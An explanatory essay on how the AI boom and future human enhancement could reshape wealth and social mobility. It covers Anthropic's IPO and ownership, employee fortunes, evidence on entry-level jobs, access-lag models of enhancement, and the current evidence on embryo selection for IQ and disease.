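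"Everyone else" includes more than 400 venture investors, none of which owns more than 5%. One of them, Iconiq, has invested more than $6 billion since 2025, and its stake is worth over $26 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* also lists GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund that has invested $4.5 billion, and some people who were rich long before the boom, such as former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money, so part of these gains will go to pension funds and universities.

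Anyone with an index fund also owns a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google. If American households owned all of those two companies' shares, divided among them in the same way as shares in general, the $308 billion would come to nearly $130,000 for an average household in the top 1% and about $50 for one in the poorer half.

Besides its Anthropic shares, Amazon holds notes that convert into more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculates that converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. Amazon and Google also earn money by selling computing to Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from partners including both companies.

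Yet both hold shares that generally carry no votes, so neither can outvote the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company jointly owned by the seven cofounders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses a majority of the board. The special share pays nothing, so the founders could give away their money and keep their votes. Here the boom has given newcomers much more influence than their wealth alone would have bought.

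### Who was allowed to buy, and when

In March 2025, when the venture firm Lightspeed led a funding round, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. By May 2026 the figure was $965 billion. The public could first buy shares in November, at $1.5 trillion, about 24 times the value of twenty months earlier. (The price of each share rose by less than that, since the company issued new ones along the way.)

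Small investors got few of the shares in Anthropic's IPO. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) says the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for them, or about 1% of Anthropic. Orders came to nearly seven times the supply, and the banks gave priority to investors who already had a stake, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the offer price.

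People who got no allocation had to buy on the market, where the first trade was at $111.50. Anyone who bought at that price and sold at the low point six days later lost a third of their money. Those who held until 3 December were up about 10%, compared with 47% for people allocated shares at $83. This fits the theory of unequal returns, but the example is one very successful company. Many private AI companies will fail, and small investors will avoid those losses too.

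OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, and Asianet Newsable doesn't expect a listing before 2027. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, and by September it was discussing a new round at $1.2 trillion or more, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), an article on OpenAI's president joining America's 50 richest people for the first time. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, leaving the rest to employees and other investors. New investors have since bought in, so those stakes are probably smaller now.

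Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns a little under 3% of the company and is worth about $25.5 billion. He already had some wealth from the payments company Stripe, where he was an early employee and still holds about $471 million of shares. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has no direct stake in it. His $3.3 billion fortune is too small for the Forbes 400, although he has far more influence than most people on the list.

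### A way up through talent

A few thousand people have needed only their skills to become wealthy from the AI boom. Anthropic paid its staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants them. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once the options vest. Some of the people who gained weren't researchers. In May 2024 the company advertised for an administrative assistant at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, with shares as a major part of the pay.

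Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how many of its employees became rich. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 staff have more than $1 million and about 600 have more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former staff have at least $1 million. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* notes that both estimates come from models. Sacra's is lower partly because it counts only shares that employees have already earned the right to keep and uses a lower value for the company.

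Other companies have paid large sums for individual researchers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, about $250 million over four years. His case fits L Rudolf L's claim that rich organisations have to share their money with talented outsiders as long as they can't buy the talent in another form.

This route to wealth may already be narrowing. Anthropic employees who got options by the end of 2023 can buy shares at an average of 52 cents, and by the IPO those shares had risen about 160-fold, to $83. For someone who joined at $83 to see the same gain, Anthropic would have to be worth $240 trillion, about twice what the world produces in a year. A newer company might still offer similar odds. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, started in 2023 and has reached a valuation of $48 billion, according to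 The Indian Express' *Top 10 youngest billionaires 2026* (2026). But AI is taking over some of the work that made these people valuable, as Nicholas Joseph, an early Anthropic employee who trains its models, pointed out in a petition in July.

### Ordinary first jobs

American colleges award about two million bachelor's degrees a year, so hardly any graduates will ever work at a leading AI company. Most people who move up economically do so through ordinary jobs, and entry-level jobs may have become harder to get.

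The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have followed young workers since the boom began. In their August 2026 update, they find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They don't see a general loss of jobs, and the update's title starts with "No Widespread Displacement". In their first paper, in 2025, they used payroll records for millions of American workers and compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm at the same time, so a bad year that hit a whole firm equally couldn't produce the result.

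It could still have another cause. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic started cutting jobs. If they cut junior programmers before junior accountants or receptionists, the figures would look much like an effect of AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records on pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations, and found no significant effect on either. But those records end in 2024, before the best coding agents came out, and a study of workers of all ages could miss a problem that mainly affects beginners.

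City Journal calls the evidence on young workers "substantially contested" and adds that skilled office workers, who are most at risk, are also among the most able to change jobs quickly. That point is fair for people with ten years' experience but weaker for those who can't find a first job. If the shortage of junior jobs lasts, it will probably help existing elites, because a graduate whose parents pay the rent can spend a year looking for work or building a start-up, which a graduate with debts usually can't do.

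### Fortunes that could still disappear

Most of the new wealth is the market value of shares that haven't been sold. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the company's shares rose from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a record $122.18 on 3 December. Each cofounder has about 239 million shares, so the value of each one's stake rose from $17.6 billion to $29.2 billion in eight days. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion. At that rate, its computing commitments equal more than 19 years of revenue, and it can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast.

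A crash would hurt new fortunes much more than old ones. If Anthropic lost 90% of its value, a cofounder with $20 billion in its stock and few other assets would have about $2 billion left. Amazon would lose roughly 5% of its own value, plus whatever it had expected to earn by selling Anthropic computing. So the present lists may overstate how many newcomers will stay on them, and a crash could restore much of the old ranking within months. If the boom continues, newcomers with nearly everything in one AI company will gain more than families with diversified investments.

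The lists also include little about the newcomers' family backgrounds. Chen's parents were Taiwanese immigrants who ran a restaurant in a small Florida town, but most earlier newcomers to the Forbes 400 grew up comfortably. If a doctor's daughter whose parents are richer than 95% of Americans founded an AI company and made $15 billion, her wealth might be several thousand times theirs, but she would have moved up only five percentile points. Forbes would call her self-made, while a study of family rank would count her as a case of persistence.

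Nobody can yet measure how much the new billionaires' children will inherit, which could depend as much on charitable giving as on share prices. All seven Anthropic cofounders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though the pledges are not legally binding. If they honor them, each would keep about $4 billion at the offer price, slightly less than the $4.4 billion an American needed to make the 2026 Forbes 400. At the price two weeks later, each would keep $5.8 billion.

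## When early access to enhancement becomes a lasting advantage

Rich people will probably be the first to have any enhancement that works. Their head start would matter a great deal if they bought up most of the property before others caught up, but little if everyone else got the same enhancement a year later.

### Better health and a better place in the queue

A benefit that exists only because others lack it is a positional advantage. A drug that raises exam scores gives an applicant this advantage when a medical school has only 100 places, because one applicant can get in only if another doesn't. Curing a man's arthritis, by contrast, helps him whether or not his neighbours still have it.

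Suppose two equally good applicants compete for a job worth $100,000. A $20,000 enhancement raises an applicant's chance of getting the job from 50% to 80% if the rival goes without it, but leaves both at 50% if both use it. The table shows each applicant's expected gain after paying for any enhancement.

| | Rival goes without | Rival uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant goes without | $50,000 | $20,000 |
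| Applicant uses it | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Each applicant does better by buying the enhancement, whatever the rival does, so both buy it and each ends up $20,000 worse off than if it didn't exist. If only one of them can afford it, that person gains $10,000 and the other loses $30,000. Lending the poorer applicant the money would make the contest fair again but waste another $20,000. If the enhancement also improves each user's health by an amount worth $25,000, however, both applicants are better off when both use it, and spreading it is better than banning it.

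Most real enhancements would probably mix the two kinds of benefit. Sparrow (2015) points out in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that a good memory or a long healthy life is worth having for its own sake, but people who want it only for that reason can still fall behind others who get a better version. A longer life also helps people keep a fortune. At a 5% return, with everything reinvested, a fortune would grow to about seven times its size over forty extra years, and it would not be divided among heirs during that time.

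Like telephones, some abilities become more useful when more people have them. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2009), imagine people whose enhanced minds let them work together in a new and extremely productive way. People without the enhancement might take part badly or not at all. They would be as healthy and clever as people are now, but they would be disabled because society's most important work had come to require abilities they lacked.

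Enhancement could also narrow gaps. Buchanan and colleagues note that some drugs give the biggest boost to people who start with less ability, and that cheap calculators helped people who were bad at arithmetic. Such a drug would widen the gap while only the rich had it, but once everyone had it, the gap would be smaller than before.

### How far behind the others would be

The access lag is the time between when wealthy people first use a technology and when people with middle or low incomes commonly use it. IQ is a convenient scale for a simple model of how this lag affects ability, although it misses many abilities that enhancement might improve. Scores average 100, and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of that.

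All the numbers in the model are invented. Rich parents start using a genetic technology in year 0, and each year's babies gain half a point more than the previous year's. Other parents get each version 15 years later. The technology stops improving once it adds 30 points.

| Year of birth | Gain, rich families | Gain, other families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
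| 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 75 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Once other families have access, the gap equals the yearly improvement (0.5 points) multiplied by the lag (15 years), or 7.5 points. It stays that size for decades while both groups improve, and disappears 15 years after the technology stops improving.

If children from rich families and other children would otherwise have had the same scores, a randomly chosen rich child would outscore one of the others about 64% of the time. That is a modest advantage in most jobs, but it matters more near the top. About one in 160 rich children would reach a score that only one in 740 of the other children reaches. If rich families had 5% of the babies, they would have about 19% of the children above that score. A gap too small for most people to notice could therefore change who becomes a leading scientist or fund manager, to the extent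 that those careers depend on IQ.

The gap summed over every birth year measures the total disadvantage. Here it is 450, the ceiling multiplied by the lag (30 × 15). The speed of progress doesn't change this total, because faster progress produces a larger gap for fewer years.

### When advantage buys more advantage

So far, we have assumed that being ahead doesn't help anyone get further ahead. But people who earn more because of an enhancement could spend the extra money on the next one. In the next table, each round of enhancement increases early users' lead in earning power by 10%, and nobody else catches up.

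| Time between rounds | Rounds in 60 years | Lead after 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years (one generation) | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 10 years | 6 | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 30 | 17 times |

Parents can choose an embryo's genes only once per child, and the child then needs decades to grow up, earn money and have children. But an adult could replace a drug or software every two years. Genetic enhancement would have to multiply the lead by more than four in each generation to produce the same 17-fold lead in two generations.

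The 17-fold figure depends on a two-year upgrade raising earning power by as much as a whole generation of better genes. If it raised it by 1% instead, the lead after 60 years would be about 1.35 times. Other people would also copy what worked. If they closed a fifth of the lead after every round (measured in logarithms), the next lead would be

next lead = (1.1 × present lead)^0.8

The lead would then never exceed about 1.5 times, no matter how many rounds there were. Here, how quickly the others can copy matters more than who starts first.

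People who miss out on adult enhancement can also catch up more easily than those who miss out on inherited enhancement. When a drug becomes cheap, a 40-year-old can start taking it that week. Cheaper embryo selection, which means choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by their genes, would do nothing for someone already born. In the access-lag model, other children born in year 60 score 7.5 points lower than rich children of the same age for the rest of their lives, unless something else helps them. An inherited lead builds slowly but lasts a lifetime, unlike a lead from drugs or software, which can grow and end quickly.

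The forum thread *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* begins with the suggestion that gene editing might let people improve their own intelligence repeatedly, as some expect AI to do. Commenters reply that each round would take at least 12 years, because enhanced children have to grow up before they can invent the next improvement. Parents are also cautious, most pregnancies are unplanned or happen without access to IVF, and only a few percent of births in rich countries involve IVF. If 3% of babies were enhanced from now on, then in 30 years only about 0.7% of people aged 20 to 65 would be enhanced. The effect on the economy as a whole would be very small, but it could be noticeable within a small elite if most of the enhanced people were its children.

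### Marriage

Parents can pass a genetic enhancement to their children, unlike the effects of a drug. *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement* calls this a particular concern with gene editing, because the effects can last for several generations and are poorly understood. How long a family keeps its advantage depends on whom its members marry.

A child gets half of each parent's genes. If a woman with a 15-point genetic gain has children with an unenhanced man, her children inherit 7.5 points of it on average, and her grandchildren inherit 3.75 if her children also marry unenhanced people. If each couple has two children, she has four grandchildren, and their gains still add up to 15 points on average.

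People tend to marry others like themselves, which slows the spread. If r is the correlation between spouses' genetic gains, the share of its lead that a family keeps in each generation is

(1 + r) / 2

At r = 0.5, the children keep 11.25 of the 15 points and the grandchildren about 8.4. Each generation keeps three-quarters of the previous generation's advantage, which is close to the persistence rate Clark and Cummins found for English surnames, though the Swedish adoption data are evidence against a genetic explanation of that rate.

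Rich parents could also enhance every new generation. The next table shows a family's average lead if it adds five points each generation and other families never get the technology.

| Correlation between spouses | After one generation | After ten generations | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | No limit |

Even when a family enhances its children in every generation, its lead stops growing fairly soon if they marry freely. The lead keeps growing for centuries only if enhanced people marry almost exclusively among themselves.

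### Two species, or a wide spread?

The best-known prediction of genetic classes comes from Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton. In his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*, parents who can afford it buy better genes for their children, and over generations society divides into the "GenRich" and the "Naturals", who eventually become separate species. In Silver's account, this results from many parents each trying to do their best for a child, without anyone planning it.

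The marriage table shows that for Silver to be right, the Naturals would have to go without the technology for centuries, and the GenRich would have to refuse to marry them for nearly as long. Neither is impossible, since some aristocracies married mostly among themselves for a long time. But a GenRich class with a 50-point lead would have an obvious reason to hire talented Naturals, and some of its members would presumably fall in love with them. Current laws are also an obstacle. Prudentia Club's *From Remaking Eden to CRISPR* (2026), a blog post, notes that most countries prohibit editing embryos intended for pregnancy, and that governments and scientists condemned He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Bans on editing don't necessarily cover embryo selection, so they slow Silver's process without ruling it out.

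Some supporters of genetic enhancement expect a continuum, with people enhanced to different degrees. They argue that clinics can't secretly enhance a whole class of children, so governments would have years to respond. As stronger methods appeared, middle-income people would get the ones that came just before. Some parents would only try to avoid disease, while others would choose as much intelligence as they could get. Even those parents could only shift the odds, because known genetic variants explain a small part of the differences between people, and upbringing and chance also matter. These supporters think strong methods could eventually cost about as much as IVF does now, if regulators and patent holders don't keep the price high.

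The access-lag model mostly supports their view as long as progress is slow. With a gap of 7.5 points, the child without early access scores higher in 36% of random pairs, so an employer couldn't tell from someone's score which group they came from. A real population would also have many different lags instead of two, which would make the groups even harder to distinguish. With a gap of 30 points, they would be much easier to tell apart, because the child without early access would score higher in only 8% of pairs.

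Other commentators fear a split between enhanced and unenhanced people within a few decades. They imagine a pill or injection that raises adults' IQ by dozens of points, and they expect that only very rich people could afford it at first. Some technologies, such as mobile phones, have reached nearly everyone within decades, but others, such as private jets, never have. These commentators think even a 30-year wait for wider access could lead the enhanced to dominate everyone else, or everyone else to revolt.

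Their fear fits the models better than Silver's, because it doesn't depend on a barrier to intermarriage and adults could receive one upgrade soon after another. But it requires a very strong enhancement, which nobody has. The comparison with private jets may be too pessimistic. A jet mostly benefits its owner, but a smarter workforce pays more tax and may cure more diseases, so a government could borrow to enhance its citizens and recover some of the money. It would have less reason to do so if machines already did the work.

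### Slow the leaders or help the others?

*From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, uses equality of opportunity to consider what a fair society should do about advantages from enhancement. Its view is roughly that society owes people help in reaching normal human function, for instance by treating a genetic disease, and has a weaker duty to raise anyone above it. The article *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* reports that the four philosophers present this "normal function model" as only a limited defence of handling treatment and enhancement differently. The article criticises even this limited defence, finding a tension within the model and doubting that their reasons support it.

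A practical problem is that what counts as normal can change. Buchanan and his later co-authors worry that people could become disabled because everyone around them has been enhanced. A duty to restore normal function might then become a duty to enhance. Some critics add that the book's arguments suit a just society better than the United States, where access to ordinary medicine is already very unequal.

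Buchanan and colleagues distinguish a few strategies, including banning harmful innovations and spreading useful ones. They expect voluntary restraint to fail, because anyone who held back would lose out to those who didn't. They propose a new international institution to help important innovations spread more widely. They aim to prevent extreme deprivation, exclusion from important kinds of work, and large inequalities of political power.

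In the access-lag model, a ban can reduce the total disadvantage by lowering the ceiling, and faster spread can reduce it by shortening the lag. Cutting the lag from 15 years to five removes two-thirds of the disadvantage and lets everyone keep the 30 points. A ban that halved the ceiling would remove only half of the disadvantage, and everyone would lose 15 points. The case for faster spread is therefore strong if the enhancement benefits people in itself, but it fails if the benefit is purely positional, as with the job applicants' $20,000 purchase, where both applicants would be better off if neither could buy.

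### Early users left behind

Sparrow thinks early access to enhancement could be a disadvantage. People can replace a phone when a better one comes out, but they can't replace the genes their parents chose for them. Sparrow argues that some implants may have the same problem, because the brain may need to learn to use them in early childhood, as deaf children's brains do with cochlear implants. Surgery in adults can also leave scars that prevent a later upgrade. But switching to a better drug or exoskeleton should often be easy.

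A bad enhancement can leave someone worse off than having no enhancement at all. Sparrow imagines a child who never learns to read because an implant provides direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and nobody makes the batteries, the child has neither a working implant nor the ability to read.

In the access-lag model, a rich child born in year 20 gains 10 points. Ordinary children born in year 35 gain the same, and those born in year 55 gain 20. The rich child therefore keeps a genetic lead only over poorer people born before year 35, because access lags by 15 years. Sparrow's own scenario is much faster. He assumes enhancements improve about as quickly as consumer electronics, so that one becomes embarrassingly out of date within ten years. People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near the peak of their powers relative to others. He thinks rapid progress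 could shrink that to two or three years in their early twenties, and they would then fall behind for the rest of a possibly very long life.

Parents would then face an unpleasant choice, because waiting another year would give their child better genes, but waiting too long would mean having no child at all. Sparrow argues that everyone has a reason to enhance while others do, yet might prefer a world where nobody could. He therefore thinks governments could be right to ban enhancements that people can't update, or to refuse to fund research on them. He accepts that his argument fails if progress is slow, because an enhancement that stayed competitive for 30 or 40 years would be much like a good education today.

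The effect of obsolescence on inequality depends largely on whether one compares people or families. An enhanced man of 50 would fall in rank as newer enhancements appeared, but his family could buy one for his granddaughter. A billionaire's family could do this in every generation, while a couple who spent all their savings on enhancing one child might not be able to help a second, let alone a grandchild. Rapid progress could therefore cause the upper middle class to lose its position while making the position of the very rich more secure.

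### If AI speeds up biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would give the world 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, a forecast much like Forethought's for technology in general. He argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that cleverer researchers could make them much sooner. For example, bacteria's CRISPR system had been known since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for about 25 years. He doesn't expect a century of progress in one year, because there is a limit to how much experiments on cells and animals, or clinical trials, can be sped up.

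His list of likely results includes lifespans of about 150 years, control over weight and reproduction, and better mental abilities. He says the worry that some of these would be "only for the rich" is valid. The next table applies a tenfold speed-up to the access-lag model and keeps the same 30-point ceiling.

| | Slow progress, 15-year lag | Fast progress, 15-year lag | Fast progress, 18-month lag |
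|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 7.5 points | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| Year of birth when the gap closes | 75 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Gap added up over birth years | 450 | 450 | 45 |

If AI speeds up discovery but not access, the gap becomes four times as large but closes 54 years sooner. The lag in access would also have to shrink tenfold to keep the gap from growing.

Amodei thinks access will be quick in rich countries, because markets bring down the price of valuable technologies and voters will demand anything that improves their lives so much. He is less sure about poor countries, but guesses that with a huge effort, perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest within five to ten years. He treats inequality of wealth as a separate and harder problem.

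Sparrow's paper, written nine years earlier, contains a good objection to the argument about markets. A given camera gets cheaper over time, but the price of the best one available stays about the same. Competition might likewise make last year's enhancement cheap while the rich moved on to this year's. A government could pay for everyone's upgrades, but it would have to keep paying. If upgrades cost $10,000 per person every five years, a figure invented for illustration, that would be $2,000 per person a year. By Amodei's figures, that is under 3% of income per person in the United States and all of it in sub-Saharan Africa.

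The blogger at Tao of Mac (2024) found the essay's optimism about health and government a little excessive, and warned that new technologies often bring problems of their own. This is more a doubt than an argument, but people do sometimes refuse things that would help them. Amodei worries that those who make the worst decisions may turn down the technologies that would improve their decisions, and so could fall further and further behind even if the technologies were free. He expects most people to accept them eventually, as they have most consumer and health products.

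Children wouldn't grow up faster even if discovery sped up tenfold, so a baby enhanced in the first year of a ten-year takeoff would be only nine or ten by the end. During a takeoff, drugs, devices and AI tools for adults would therefore matter much more than genes. Genetic enhancement might never affect who leads the economy. Several people in the biological-takeoff thread think it will be easier to write a better mind in software than to redesign the human one, and if machines outperformed enhanced people, most of the reward for being enhanced would disappear. Enhancement would still improve health and help in contests where people insisted on human competitors, such as elections and perhaps marriage.

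### Turning a temporary lead into property

An early user of an enhancement can stay richer than her rivals even after they catch up in ability. Say a drug raises a lawyer's pay by $20,000 a year for 15 years, until her rivals can afford it and the extra pay disappears. If she saved all of it at a 5% return, she would have about $430,000. If the economy still ran on human work, her rivals could save too, and some would overtake her. If machines took over her profession just as the drug became cheap, her rivals would match her ability but have no way to earn money with it.

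The amounts could be much larger for someone already rich. In the models of full automation, a billionaire whose better judgement earned him higher returns for 15 years could keep the resulting lead in wealth after everyone else had caught up in ability. He might not need enhancement, since the best private AI could give him the same advantage.

Early access to enhancement becomes dangerous if everyone else has to wait until there is no well-paid work left. In a ten-year takeoff, people who waited 15 years would get the enhancement too late for it to make them rich. If they waited only two years, they would have eight years to use it.

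## Embryo selection and other enhancements now on sale

Nobody can yet buy anything close to the 30-point gain in the access-lag model. A couple having IVF in 2026 can pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, and choosing the top one will probably add a few IQ points. Healthy adults can take stimulants, which have small effects that wear off within a day. Surgeons have put brain implants into people with paralysis and other serious conditions, but no company sells the implants to healthy people.

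### From egg retrieval to transfer

The woman first takes hormones for about ten days so that many eggs ripen at once, and a doctor collects them with a needle. The clinic fertilises the eggs and grows the embryos for five to seven days. An embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would later form the placenta. The clinic usually freezes the embryos while a laboratory reads the DNA in those cells. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) explains that laboratories often read each embryo's DNA only lightly and work out the rest from the parents' DNA.

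The company then calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. An embryo carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. The company multiplies the number of copies by a weight for that variant, then adds up the results. Researchers get the weights from studies of hundreds of thousands of adults, which test millions of variants, one at a time, for a link with the trait.

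The parents use the scores to choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the uterus. Selection doesn't change the embryo's DNA, so if none of the embryos has a good combination of the parents' genes, the company can't make one that does.

### The gain from choosing the best embryo

The average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = E(n) × σ × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ is the trait's standard deviation, and R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains in the population. The formula halves R² because the score's variance among embryos of the same couple is about half its variance among unrelated people.

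IQ has a standard deviation of 15. If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 4.7 points among unrelated people and 3.4 points among one couple's embryos. The highest of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten embryos has an expected IQ about 5 points above the average one. With five embryos, the figures are 1.16 standard deviations and about 4 points.

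| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain than the one before. A couple would need more than 500 embryos to double the gain from selecting among ten, and no woman produces that many in one IVF cycle.

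### Why most couples would gain less

The formula assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Suppose instead that each transfer works half the time, and that the couple tries the next-best embryo after each failure. With five embryos and a score that explains 10%, the average gain for couples who have a baby falls from 3.9 points to 2.2. With ten embryos it falls from 5.2 to 3.8. Parents who want two children also have to use a lower-ranked embryo for one of them. Older women often have only one or two usable embryos, so they have little or no choice.

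A score can also predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. Children from prosperous homes may do well on tests partly because of those homes, and a study of strangers will then credit any variants that are common in prosperous families. Those variants are useless for choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that some early studies confused the effects of genes with those of the home, and that companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings. Genetically similar couples also have less to choose from, because their embryos vary less.

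Most of the people in the underlying studies had European ancestry, and the scores work less well for everyone else. In a test on American children, Herasight's intelligence score kept 89% of its strength among Hispanic children, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the last group had only 136 children. For African Americans, a gain of 3.9 points would therefore fall to 2.6. Capalbo and colleagues note that embryos of parents with mixed ancestry can differ in how much of each ancestry they inherit. Ranking them by score might then amount to ranking them by ancestry.

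Parents rarely care about only one trait. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits with equally good scores, the gain in each is half what they would get by choosing on that trait alone. Some variants linked to high test scores are also linked to autism and anorexia. Herasight's researchers looked for harmful side effects of their score in American children but found mostly good effects, such as fewer symptoms of ADHD. However, the children were nine or ten years old, and anorexia usually starts later.

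### Estimates from 2019 to 2026

The best-known early estimate comes from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), which used theory, simulated embryos and data from real families. It put the average gain from selection at about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height, with a wide range of possible results for any one child. In most of the large families studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

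Two American companies now claim about twice as much for IQ. Herasight offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). Nucleus Genomics, whose backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, released a new set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. The table applies the selection formula to the companies' results from siblings and assumes that every embryo transfer succeeds.

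| Score | Variance explained | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | about 4% | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 13% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Herasight, corrected for errors in the test | 21% | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Nucleus, corrected for errors in the test | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Herasight tested its genetic score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The study's reasoning test has 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. Luck affects these results, so a genetic score should predict true ability better than it predicts performance on this test. Herasight therefore adjusted its result upwards, using the correlation of 0.61 between people's first and second attempts. The method is standard, but the size of the adjustment depends on that correlation. In a smaller sample of American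 children who took a longer set of tests, the corrected gain from choosing among ten embryos works out at about 6.7 points.

Outsiders can't fully check these figures. Herasight keeps the details of its score secret for commercial reasons, and the editor of the journal that published its results noted that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score explains. One reviewer wanted to reject the paper because of this. The company did run the same tests on a score built from public data, and others can repeat those tests. Nucleus's figures come from its own white paper.

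The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev estimated an upper limit on the IQ gain from embryo selection before either company's current score came out. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he started from a sibling study suggesting that common variants could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. At that limit, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 points. He notes that the same person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart. Herasight's uncorrected estimate of 5.8 points is just under his limit and its corrected estimate is above it, so much of the disagreement seems to be about the correction.

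Gusev also worries that researchers don't understand what the genetic scores measure. In one analysis of the UK Biobank, variants that seemed to raise carriers' test scores tended to be associated with lower test scores in people who had a parent with the variant but didn't inherit it. The most likely explanation is an unidentified bias in the data, which could affect the genetic scores that companies sell.

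Advertising has made the gain sound larger. Kian Sadeghi, Nucleus's founder, announced that Vitruvian could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without the service, parents would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the expected gain from using it is half that gap. A week before the announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog had recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

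The watchdog had a point. Siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average, but even if Nucleus's score explains 19% of the variance, the sibling with the higher score would be the smarter one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Between 2019 and 2026, the claimed gain from selecting among five embryos rose from 2.5 points to 5.4, or about 0.4 points a year. That happens to be close to the 0.5 points a year in the access-lag model, though some of the rise comes from correcting for errors in the test. The rise can't continue for long. The online essay *Embryo selection* estimated that selecting among ten embryos with a perfect score based on common variants would gain about 9 points. This ceiling is higher than Gusev's because the essay relied on studies of unrelated people, but still less than a third of the 30 points in the model.

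### Selecting against disease

Many parents care more about disease than about IQ, and the percentages look much better for disease. Capalbo and colleagues report that choosing the best of five embryos could cut the risk of schizophrenia or Crohn's disease by nearly half. A small genetic shift can do this because many people who get a disease are only just above the level of risk at which it appears.

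Halving the risk of a rare disease, however, changes a child's chances very little. About 1% of people develop schizophrenia, so halving the risk raises a child's chance of avoiding it from 99% to 99.5%. About 200 couples would have to use the service to prevent one case. For a condition defined by a cut-off, such as severe obesity, even the halving may be misleading. Gusev gives the example of a person whose body mass index falls from 41 to 40, which is enough to drop below the cut-off but leaves nearly all the same health problems.

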